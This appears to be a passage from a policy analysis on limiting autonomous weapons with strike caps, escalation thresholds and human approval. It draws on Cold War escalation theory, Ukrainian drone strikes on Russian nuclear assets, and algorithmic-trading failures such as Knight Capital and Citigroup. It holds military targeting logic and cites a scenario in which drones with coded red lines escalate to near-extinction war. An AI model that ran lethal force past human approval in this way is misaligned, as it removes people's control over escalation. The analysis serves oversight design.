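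President Johnson also stopped the bombing from May 13 to 18, 1965, to see how North Vietnam and the Viet Cong would respond. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of May 10*, they called the pause a ruse and kept attacking, and Johnson then resumed the strikes. A pause when autonomous forces reach a cap gives leaders a similar chance to observe their opponent, but the opponent may draw its own conclusions about why the shooting stopped.

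Rolling Thunder is an awkward precedent because it failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine blames the failure on the strategy, objectives and rules that political leaders in Washington imposed over professional military advice. That is a serious warning for anyone who wants a distant official to limit strikes. It applies less to the strait force, because Rolling Thunder was meant to bomb a government into negotiating, while the strait force's cap is meant to keep a clash from spreading. The cap could do that even if the force did poorly in the fighting.

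### Has human pace been the limit?

Defenders of the existing rules can reply that nobody needed to count engagements because human slowness already limited them. Crews have to plan, fly, rearm and sleep, and officers have to read requests before they approve them. On this view, counting becomes necessary only when machines remove those delays.

The record of Rolling Thunder supports only part of this. The Air Force and Navy flew more than 350,000 combat sorties over North Vietnam in about three years and eight months, or about 260 a day and 65 every six hours. Not every sortie ended in a strike, and the force was much larger than the one in the strait, but people working at human pace were evidently able to carry out a great deal of bombing. Washington chose the pace of one mission a week in March 1965, and people were able to fly more when it wanted more.

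Approval can be fast, as it reportedly was with Israel's Lavender system, so it limits the rate of strikes only when few people can give it and they take time over each decision. If one officer must approve every cross-border strike and spends 15 minutes on each, a force can make at most 24 in six hours. That limit no longer applies if 60 machines can strike without the officer's approval.

Human forces often lift the limit themselves when the fighting gets heavy. In the Army manual's example, commanders hand engagement authority to the leaders of Avenger teams, which operate short-range air-defense missiles, as an air battle intensifies. This is sensible when aircraft are about to bomb the people being defended. But it also means that human approval slows a force least when events are moving fastest, whereas a fixed cap would stay the same throughout.

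Human approvers have supplied memory more reliably than slowness. An officer who receives a fifth request in an hour remembers the first four and may ask what is going on. The standing rules depend on this kind of attention, since they describe rules of engagement as a tool that can never replace a commander's sound judgment. We don't know how often such a question has stopped an escalation, because an officer who hesitates and then refuses a strike rarely leaves a public record. But a machine that tests each target separately would not take the earlier requests into account. A counter would show the approver that four strikes had taken place, but the approver would still have to judge whether they were going wrong.

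## Defining escalatory actions so that software can check them

Software can count escalatory strikes only if a drafter has specified which strikes are escalatory. Whether a strike is escalatory depends on what people in another government believe, which no sensor can measure. The drafter has to replace "escalatory" with conditions that software can test, and accept that these conditions will sometimes misclassify strikes.

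### Facts, roles and interpretations

Suppose the strait force's software proposes a missile strike on a radar station 30 km inside the neighboring state. The software could test three kinds of condition before firing.

Some criteria are facts about the act: where the missile will land, what type it is, and what class of target it will hit. Software can get these from the force's navigation, weapons inventory and sensor data. The data can be wrong, but people can check it afterwards, and two people with the same data will usually agree. The main exception is borders, because the two sides may draw them differently. Ukraine considers a Ukrainian strike in Crimea to be inside its own territory, while Russia considers it a strike on Russia. A careful drafter would load both sides' maps and treat a strike as cross-border if it crosses a border on either map.

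Other conditions concern the target's role. A radar station may guide air-defense missiles, warn of nuclear attack, or both, and a bunker may shelter a battalion's staff or the head of state. A drone's sensors usually can't detect the difference, so the software has to rely on an intelligence file compiled earlier from partial evidence. That file can become wrong without any visible change in the target.

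The remaining conditions concern the other side's interpretation, such as whether the neighbor will take the strike as the start of an invasion. This is even harder to judge than hostile intent, because the software would have to predict a reaction to a strike that has not happened yet. According to NSI (2024), the early stages of a crisis may be the most volatile because governments often do not yet understand how the other side will perceive their actions, or where the red lines are. The neighbor's leaders may never have considered how they would respond to the loss of that radar, in which case intelligence cannot reveal their response.

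NATO ran into this problem in 1995, during its air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army. Planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defense target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. It was the first use of cruise missiles in the conflict, and Serb leaders took it as a major escalation. The planners knew the weapon, the target and the place but had not foreseen this reaction.

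Software could still have flagged that strike, because a log of earlier strikes would have shown that the weapon was new to the conflict. This suggests using facts about the act as stand-ins for the other side's interpretation. *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations* (Jones, 1980) described confrontations by six factors: the participants, the place, the degree of superpower involvement, the superpowers' declared policies, the weapons and the targets. A machine can log the place, weapon and target of every strike it makes. A "first-use" condition would hold any strike that is the first in its district, the first with its type of weapon or the first against its class of target.

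The strait force's bar on new target classes is already a condition of this sort, and it could be extended to weapons and districts. With 5 districts, 6 weapon types and 10 target classes, the approver would face at most 21 first-use decisions. If every combination needed its own approval, there could be 300. Approving each district, weapon type and target class separately is easier to run, but it would allow the force to fire a cruise missile approved for use against ships at a radar in a district where it had used only small drones.

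First-use conditions miss gradual escalation. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping in the Second World War began as a minor effort and eventually wrecked Japan's economy, yet no single attack marked a fundamental change. A rate limit suits such cases better because it depends on the number of attacks, even when each resembles the last.

### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's landmarks

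Cold War strategists worked on a similar problem when they tried to identify which acts would turn a limited war into a general one. The best-known answer is Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", from his book *On Escalation* (1965). A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) describes its 44 rungs and six thresholds. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top rung is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal.

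Software can't rely on giving every act a rung number and requiring approval above a certain rung, because the ladder is too coarse at the level where the strait force operates. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counted almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung fifteen. That leaves fourteen rungs for everything milder, including crises in which nobody fires a shot.

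The rungs also do not have to come in order. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) compared the ladder with Russia's war in Ukraine and judged that the framework held up, although the two sides had skipped some rungs and reached others later than Kahn expected. So software can't assume that an act is safe because the conflict has already passed a higher rung. Georgetown Security Studies Review also notes that Kahn warned against treating the ladder as a rigid template, so he would probably have agreed. Arms Control Wonk (2009) makes a more basic criticism, that Cold War writing on escalation relied too heavily on leaders choosing rationally.

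Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces a passage in which Kahn also compares escalation to an elevator in a department store with seven floors, each offering options of varying intensity. This metaphor is more useful to a drafter because it treats a few boundaries as much more important than the many small differences between them. A drafter could put an escalation threshold at each boundary and use a rate limit to control how much the force does between boundaries.

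Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining in war, observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies often limit a war without negotiating. Each side shows by its conduct what it will refrain from, and the other side has to recognize the pattern. Such limits must be simple, because there is "little room for fine print" when the two sides aren't talking. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book.

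In the Second World War the limit on poison gas was "no gas", whereas a limit of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and the other side did not bomb American bases in Japan. Schelling thought national borders and rivers both stand out as limits, and he called a border marked by a river, such as the Yalu, "doubly distinctive".

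On this account, the strait force's border threshold is well chosen. Its bar on new target classes is too, if the neighbor would recognize those classes. Schelling gives an example from late 1964. Syrian artillery, which had often shelled Israeli outposts, fired on civilians, and Israel replied with aircraft instead of the usual ground fire. Both changes would have triggered a first-use condition.

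The limit of 4 strikes in 6 hours does badly by the same standard. Schelling asked of a limit of ten nuclear weapons, "Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" The neighbor is unlikely to see a difference in kind between a fourth strike and a fifth. But a rate limit can work even if the neighbor doesn't recognize it, because its purpose is to bring a person back into the decision. Other countries wouldn't recognize the 50 km perimeter either, but it gives the force a safety margin around a nuclear site, which they would recognize.

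Schelling's account also supports banning all strikes on the most sensitive targets rather than allowing a few. He argued that once leaders accept using nuclear weapons on one unique target, they will find it easier to justify a second and a third. A rule against striking any early-warning radar is therefore easier to keep, and easier for an opponent to believe, than a rule that allows one strike a month.

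No list of thresholds will cover every cause of escalation. Schelling thought China entered the Korean War mainly to stop American forces from conquering the whole country, and he saw no obvious incident that set it off. Similarly, the strait force could respect every threshold and still provoke the neighbor's ally by winning. RAND (2016) also describes how states can "stretch" stated or tacit thresholds through aggressive conduct. Because a threshold may come to mean little within months, a drafter should give each one a review date.

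### Targets with a nuclear and a conventional job

The hardest targets to classify are those that serve nuclear and conventional forces at once. James Acton, in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), examined how conventional weapons increasingly threaten the radars, satellites and communication links that both kinds of force share. An army may attack such a system to win a conventional battle and, in doing so, damage its opponent's ability to detect a nuclear attack or command its own nuclear weapons. Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement". He identifies several ways in which it could lead to nuclear war:

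- **Crisis instability:** a state fears that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them soon.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** a state mistakes an attack with a conventional purpose for preparation for a nuclear one.
- **The damage-limitation window:** a state that plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they launch fears that it is about to lose the chance. Acton thinks such an operation would almost certainly fail, but leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option.

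Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* describes Acton's example of a misread attack. Russia might strike American early-warning satellites to get its non-nuclear missiles past defenses in Europe, and Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing for nuclear war.

A target database needs to allow several roles for each entry. If it has only one field for a target's function, it might label a radar "air defense" and omit its nuclear role. A single nuclear role should be enough to require approval.

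Roles can also change because of what the attacker does. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, considers Russian early-warning satellites that may have had no part in conventional fighting. If the United States deployed long-range gliding missiles with conventional warheads, the same satellites, unchanged, would help track them, giving American commanders a reason to attack the satellites. Whoever maintains the strait force's list should therefore review it when their own side gets a new weapon as well as when the neighbor does.

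### Ukrainian attacks on Russian nuclear forces as a test

Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces with drones several times. People planned the strikes on early-warning radars in 2024 and on bomber bases in 2025, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a cap on autonomous action would have prevented the strikes. They are still a good test of whether a proposed definition would have sent the decision to strike to an approver.

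On May 22, 2024, drones struck an early-warning radar site at Armavir, a Russian city east of Crimea, and damaged at least one of its two radars. A second attack that month targeted a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images of Orsk showed signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar.

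The location of the Armavir radar would have been easy to check. Within two days of the first strike, the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen had posted its coordinates, which Charter 97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear 'Shield'* (2024) reproduces to the nearest second of arc, or about 30 meters. But software compares coordinates only with the sites on its list, and a list of reactors and warhead stores would omit an early-warning radar.

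A check on target class could have failed too. Acton (2024) noted in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that, after two years of war, another Ukrainian strike on a Russian radar might seem unremarkable. Software that used the class "radar" would have treated Armavir as a familiar target. Software with a separate class for strategic early-warning radars would have required approval.

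Well-informed people disagreed about the radars' role. A Ukrainian intelligence source said both sites monitored Ukrainian forces in the south, while an American official said neither had supported Russia's war. Acton calculated, allowing for the Earth's curvature and the height of the antennas, that Armavir could see a narrow sector that included Crimea and could probably detect some ballistic missiles there. Orsk was too far away and faced the wrong direction.

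But this dispute was about whether the radars had a conventional role. Nobody denied that Russia had built them to warn of nuclear attack, so a rule that flags any target with a nuclear role would have flagged both sites either way. The result of a rule based on the target's main role in the war would have depended on Acton's geometry.

Russia's interpretation was harder to establish, even afterwards. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" on June 3. Russian doctrine allowed for nuclear use after a conventional attack on nuclear command and control, but Acton thought this unlikely and found louder threats or a higher alert level more plausible. He also worried that Moscow might believe Washington had ordered the strikes. The system had some redundancy, so losing one radar probably did little harm. Much of the danger therefore depended on whether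 Russia expected Ukraine to hit more radars.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine sent drones against bombers at four air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 targets. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, gives a likely toll of seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Ukrainian agents had launched the drones from mobile bases already in Russia, so a rule that counts aircraft crossing the border would have recorded none of them. The strait force's limit should therefore apply to any strike that lands across the border, wherever the weapon was launched.

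The bombers were another case of entanglement, because the Tu-95MS can carry nuclear weapons but also launches conventional cruise missiles. A drafter could have taken a ready-made list of nuclear bombers from New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that was due to expire in February 2026. The treaty covered the Tu-95MS but not the Tu-22M3, so software using that list would have flagged seven of the eleven bombers destroyed.

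Experts disagreed sharply about the risk. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza in *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025) that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in nuclear retaliation and that Ukraine's attack did not justify a nuclear response under Russian doctrine. The American envoy Keith Kellogg, quoted in The Kyiv Independent, said risk levels were "going way up" because you don't know what the other side will do. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* emphasizes that Ukraine attacked even though Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response.

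Podvig also thought Ukraine had been careful to hit only bombers that took part in attacks on its territory, and had not attacked the Tu-160. Liang reports that Ukraine claimed to have attacked Tu-160s as well, although no images show that it destroyed any. If the claim is true, Podvig may have mistaken a failed attack for restraint. An opponent also has difficulty telling the two apart.

Raymond Gough's *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds* (2025) describes a forecasting workshop held in February 2025 by the Open Nuclear Network, a risk-reduction program. About 15 experts estimated a 23 percent chance that, by the end of 2026, Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian missile or launch platform capable of delivering nuclear weapons. That was their highest estimate for any nuclear or radiological scenario they considered, and Ukraine did so within four months. One event can't show that the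 estimate was wrong. But the experts had time to think and were forecasting only the attack, while software that checks how an adversary would interpret an action would also have to forecast Russia's reaction.

That reaction depends partly on what happens after the strike. More than 40 aircraft were first reported damaged or destroyed, but later counts were less than half that. Gough argues that inflated figures could fuel pressure to retaliate whatever the real damage. He also warns that Ukraine might conclude from the lack of a major response that it could safely attack missile silos or submarine bases. Developers who train a classifier on outcomes could make the same mistake. They would have only a handful of attacks on nuclear forces to use as examples, none followed by nuclear war, and might label them all "not escalatory".

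### Writing the rules in logic

Researchers have been turning the laws of war and rules of engagement into code for years, and their work shows which parts are easy. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and works in four steps:

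1. It turns sensor data and mission orders into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It tests these statements against a list of prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks that at least one order requires the attack. If none does, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that destroys the target with the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great.

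The rule protecting cultural property, for example, applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its designated kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery. In another, a drone found a convoy between a hospital and an apartment building. It chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in a nearby taxi.

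The logic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the first step. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately and report how certain they were. Their published rules cover facts about the act and the legal status of the target, but not how the enemy will react or how many attacks came before. A count of earlier attacks would be easy to add, because "the force has made 4 cross-border strikes in the last 6 hours" is either true or false.

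More recent work does more to specify who can authorize an action than to define the action itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement and mission plans as executable legal clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For certain classes of engagement, a commander could require a separate "allow" from each of several designated officers before force is used, so that one compromised component could not authorize it alone. This would suit an escalation threshold well. However, the published example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and the proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

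Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, turn two principles of the law of war into a minimum score for human control over a cyber weapon. The principles are distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, and proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm. With their chosen weights, the minimum is

0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*),

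where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With π at 0.85 and *R* at 15, the minimum is 0.875 out of 1. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are illustrative and that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. Changing *R* from 5 to 50 moves the minimum only from 0.835 to 0.889, while raising π from 0.85 to 1 moves it from 0.875 to 0.98. The result therefore depends mostly on what the target is, which is the information a machine in the field is least sure of.

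These projects mainly formalize the law on how to fight. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) turns legal targeting norms into tests for language models but explicitly excludes the law on when states may use force. A drafter who borrows such rules still has to add the escalation conditions.

### A definition for the strait force

For the strait force, those conditions could form a short rule. The software holds a proposed strike for approval if

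(*B* and *n* ≥ 4) or *F* or (*d* − *e* < 50) or *R*.

- *B* is true if the strike would land across the border on either side's map.
- *n* is the number of cross-border strikes in the last 6 hours.
- *F* is true if the strike would be the first in its district, with its type of weapon or against its class of target.
- *d* is the distance in kilometers from the point of impact to the nearest listed nuclear site, and *e* is how far the weapon might miss.
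- *R* is true if the target has a nuclear or leadership role, or if the software can't rule one out.

The allowance for error matters near the distance limit. If a missile might miss by half a kilometer, the software must hold a strike aimed 50.3 km from a nuclear site. The last clause of *R* matters more, because without it a target that nobody has assessed would pass as harmless. The rule doesn't account for how the neighbor might interpret an action, so the approver and whoever writes the lists must judge that.

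Software can check most of the rule with only a map, a clock and a log, but for *R* it has to know the target's role. It can look up fixed sites in a list, but missile trucks and command vehicles move, so it has to estimate their role from sensor data. It will make mistakes, and because escalatory strikes are rare, most of the alarms from even a good classifier will be false.

Suppose the force proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are truly escalatory. The classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

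| | Sent to a person | Allowed through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalatory | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not escalatory | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags, or 28 percent, are correct. Flagging still cuts the approver's work from 250 hours to 17, at 15 minutes per strike, because the approver reviews 68 strikes instead of all 1,000. But an approver who finds that most flags are false may start approving flagged strikes without much thought.

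The share of flagged strikes that are escalatory falls as the force does more routine work. If the same 20 escalatory strikes were among 10,000 proposals, the classifier would send 518 to a person, and fewer than 4 percent of those would be escalatory. A classifier that tried to predict the neighbor's interpretation would presumably be less accurate. If it caught 70 percent of escalatory strikes and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others, it would send 210 of the original 1,000 strikes to a person and miss 6 of the 20 escalatory ones.

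A classifier that misses an average of one escalatory strike in 20 has about a 64 percent chance of missing at least one in a set of 20, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). But the errors will often be related. If the software mistakes one model of nuclear command vehicle for an ordinary radio truck, it will probably do so every time, and could allow all 20 strikes.

Counting cross-border strikes gives some protection against such a blind spot. Even if the software misclassified every target's role, it could make only 4 strikes across the border before a person checked what it was doing. The drafter should therefore count every cross-border strike toward the limit, including those the classifier labels harmless.

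### When a coded line prescribes a response

Writing red lines into software may also be dangerous. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine states defending their borders with millions of drones. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their defense policies and coding them into the drones. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack at once, which crosses a more serious line and sets off a larger response. Leaders who try to stop the fighting look weak at home, and it grows into a war that kills almost everyone.

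This scenario offers no evidence of how likely such a war is, but the mechanism is sound. It depends on rules that require a force to attack if the other side crosses a line. An action cap requires a force to wait before crossing a line itself, so adding one can only reduce what the force may do without human involvement. If two opposing forces had only rules that withhold action, one side's mistake would not trigger an automatic attack by the other.

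Real forces will have rules that require attacks as well as rules that forbid them. Arkin's governor, for instance, includes both, and one of its simulated orders requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. A cap added to such a system would limit how often it could follow that order but would not remove the order. The drafter should therefore make sure that prohibitions override orders to attack, as they do in Arkin's design, and that reaching the cap triggers only a pause and a request.

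A cap may also change how the neighbor interprets later strikes. If the neighbor knows that the force needs approval for a fifth strike, it can dismiss the first four as a machine's error but has good reason to regard the fifth as a government decision.

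## Learning from order limits in financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges have imposed automatic limits on trading programs for years, and regulators have published minute-by-minute accounts of days when those limits worked, failed or did not exist. These accounts are probably the best public evidence of how well limits on fast software work under stress.

### One order and four limits

Suppose a program at an American brokerage generates an order to sell 50,000 shares. The order is subject to four kinds of limit, the first applied inside the brokerage and the last covering the whole market.

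A brokerage must check each order before sending it to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set out this duty as Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The broker's controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the whole firm. They must also block orders in securities the customer may not trade, and orders that appear to be mistakes because they are duplicates or because their price or size is out of range, either individually or over a short period. The ban on restricted securities works like an escalation threshold, and the short-period limit works like a rate limit.

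The SEC lets each broker set its own limits. But with few exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise the limit on its own program. The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply.

The European Union has similar rules, including the closest thing in finance to an action cap. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a trading firm to limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When the strategy reaches that limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

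The second limit is a throttle on messages (orders, changes and cancellations). EU rules require exchanges to limit how many orders each member may send per second. A throttle protects the exchange's computers from overload and also slows a runaway program. Under a 2020 rule, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) expects futures exchanges to have controls that prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, but largely lets the exchanges design them.

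The next limit is a price band on the individual stock. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, describe how the American version worked at that time. For large companies, the band extended 5 percent above and below a recent average price, and was twice as wide just after the market opened. If the best price on offer stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that stock stopped everywhere for at least five minutes.

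The last limit halts the whole market. JD Supra's *Refresher on U.S. Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* gives the triggers as of March 2020. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, all trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day.

The broker's check and the throttle restrain one participant, so they are caps. Price bands and market-wide halts are circuit breakers, because they respond to prices that everybody's trades move together. The limits also differ in who controls them:

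| Limit | Who sets the figure | Who applies it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's check | The broker, within the regulator's rules | The broker | The trader, if the limit is "soft"; nobody on the trading desk, if it is "hard" |
| Message throttle | The exchange, or a firm for its own systems | Whoever set it | The exchange, or the firm's monitoring staff |
| Price band | The exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | Every exchange and off-exchange venue | No trader; the pause lasts at least five minutes |
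| Market-wide halt | The exchanges, with SEC approval | Every exchange | No trader; it ends after 15 minutes or the next day |

These rules change often. The SEC first approved the plan for price bands in 2012 as an experiment. SEC (2017) changed how trading reopens after a pause, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the plan permanent. A drafter should copy the design of such a rule but look up the current figures before quoting them.

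### The flash crash and a rate limit that grew

Scharre used the flash crash of May 6, 2010, to show that interacting programs can do damage nobody intended. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the regulators' account, which is also useful for thinking about limits.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

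The program's pace therefore depended on everyone else's, and it sped up when trading became frantic. A military cap written as a share of all activity would have the same flaw. If the strait force could make a tenth of all strikes in the area, an exchange of 400 strikes would allow it 40, while the fixed limit of 4 would not rise with the fighting.

By 2:45:28 the price of the E-Mini had fallen more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. An automatic function at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price steadied and soon began to recover. The regulators concluded that a pause can work. This is only one case, though, and the price might have recovered without the pause.

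Five seconds is also too short for a person to work out what is happening. The pause probably helped because it let programs reset and new orders arrive. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a similar function in which customers can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. A military cap is supposed to bring in a human decision, so the success of a five-second halt is little help in deciding how long the strait force should wait.

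The trouble then spread to individual stocks, where other pauses seem to have made it worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far, and many of these systems paused at about the same time. Staff had to check whether the prices were real and whether their firms could bear the risk, and many firms cut back or withdrew. So few buyers were left that some shares traded for a penny. Other shares traded for as much as $100,000, but the market-wide circuit breakers never tripped.

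Each firm's pause was reasonable by itself. The same problem could arise in a military coalition if several forces, each with its own cap, reached their caps in the same hour and left a stretch of coast where no force could do more than defend itself. The coalition's commander needs to know which forces are likely to reach their caps at the same time.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

In 2012, Knight Capital handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American listed stocks. On August 1, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

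Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test Power Peg again.

In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that flag, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second, from 212 parent orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to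 the router.

Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. Senior staff saw positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them.

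The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which is the most useful finding for the strait force. A counter inside the program that plans strikes can disappear in a software update, as Knight's did, so a separate component should count launches. It should also be able to block the next launch, because a person watching a count on a screen would react too slowly to limit software that makes 1,500 trades a second.

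Knight's attempted repair added to its losses. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The strait force's crews would need orders to stop a faulty system before diagnosing it.

The SEC also objected to how Knight had handled an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

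### Citigroup's hard and soft limits

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Britain's markets regulator and bank regulator both investigated and published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), respectively.

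Citigroup's order-entry system had hard limits, which a trader could not override, and soft limits, which a trader could. The table shows what happened to the basket at each control. The amounts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Stage | Value remaining | What removed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | $444 billion | |
| After hard limits at order entry | $196 billion | 58 orders were above $2 billion or 200 million shares |
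| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion | 7 orders had missing data or closed markets |
| Not suspended during trading | $24.6 billion | Four controls suspended 242 orders |
| Sold | $1.4 billion | The trader cancelled after about 14 minutes |

Most of the suspensions were apparently for exceeding a limit on message rate, so that limit prevented much of the potential selling. The final reduction, from $24.6 billion to $1.4 billion, occurred because the algorithm was spreading each order over the day and had sold only a small part when the trader noticed a growing position that should not have been there. The sales were still 24 times the intended amount and coincided with a brief fall in European markets. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it nearly £62 million in total.

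The hard limit of $2 billion applied to each stock separately, so it would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach $698 billion. Military approval rules that test each engagement alone have the same weakness. Citigroup's New York desk had guarded against this since 2013 with a hard limit on the total value of a basket, but nobody had extended that limit to London. By 2022 it stood at $4 billion, almost 70 times the size of the trade the London desk intended. It would still have cancelled the whole basket, which shows that a limit on the total can catch a gross error without being finely tuned.

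The soft limits did not stop the order. The system showed the trader 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 lines visible, and a single click dismissed every soft one. One of them was about the basket's total value, but because a data feed had failed, it showed only that the total could not be found. The same failure left the field the trader used to check the size without a real price, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58 million, which looked right. A final box showed the true total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

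The cap on the strait force is a soft limit in one respect, since the approver can allow a fifth strike. It will be stronger than Citigroup's only if the approver is someone other than the operator who wants the strike. At Citigroup, the person who made the mistake could also approve the order. The government could add a higher hard limit, perhaps 20 cross-border strikes in a day, that nobody in the field can lift. If the software can't count the strikes, it should hold the strike instead of displaying a warning.

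Citigroup had also weakened one of its controls. The algorithm suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the permitted move from 5 to 15 percent, and they did not review the new setting until after the accident. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more orders. American examiners also look for this problem. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, calls for temporary changes to be returned to their earlier values. A commander who raises the strait force's limit from 4 to 12 during a bad week should have to set an end date for the increase.

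The teams assigned to monitor these orders did not act in time. The desk that normally watched them was short-staffed because of leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. The replacements received 284 alerts about large orders and did not escalate them. They telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, without realizing that their own firm was selling. A second monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

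### Halts that slowed a recovery

Limits can also do harm when they work as written. On August 24, 2015, American share prices dropped sharply as the market opened. The price-band rule hit exchange-traded funds (ETFs) hardest. These funds hold baskets of shares and trade like a single stock. Gerig and Murphy, then economists at the SEC, counted pauses in 302 of 1,569 ETFs. Many paused repeatedly, and halts across all securities totaled 1,278 that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

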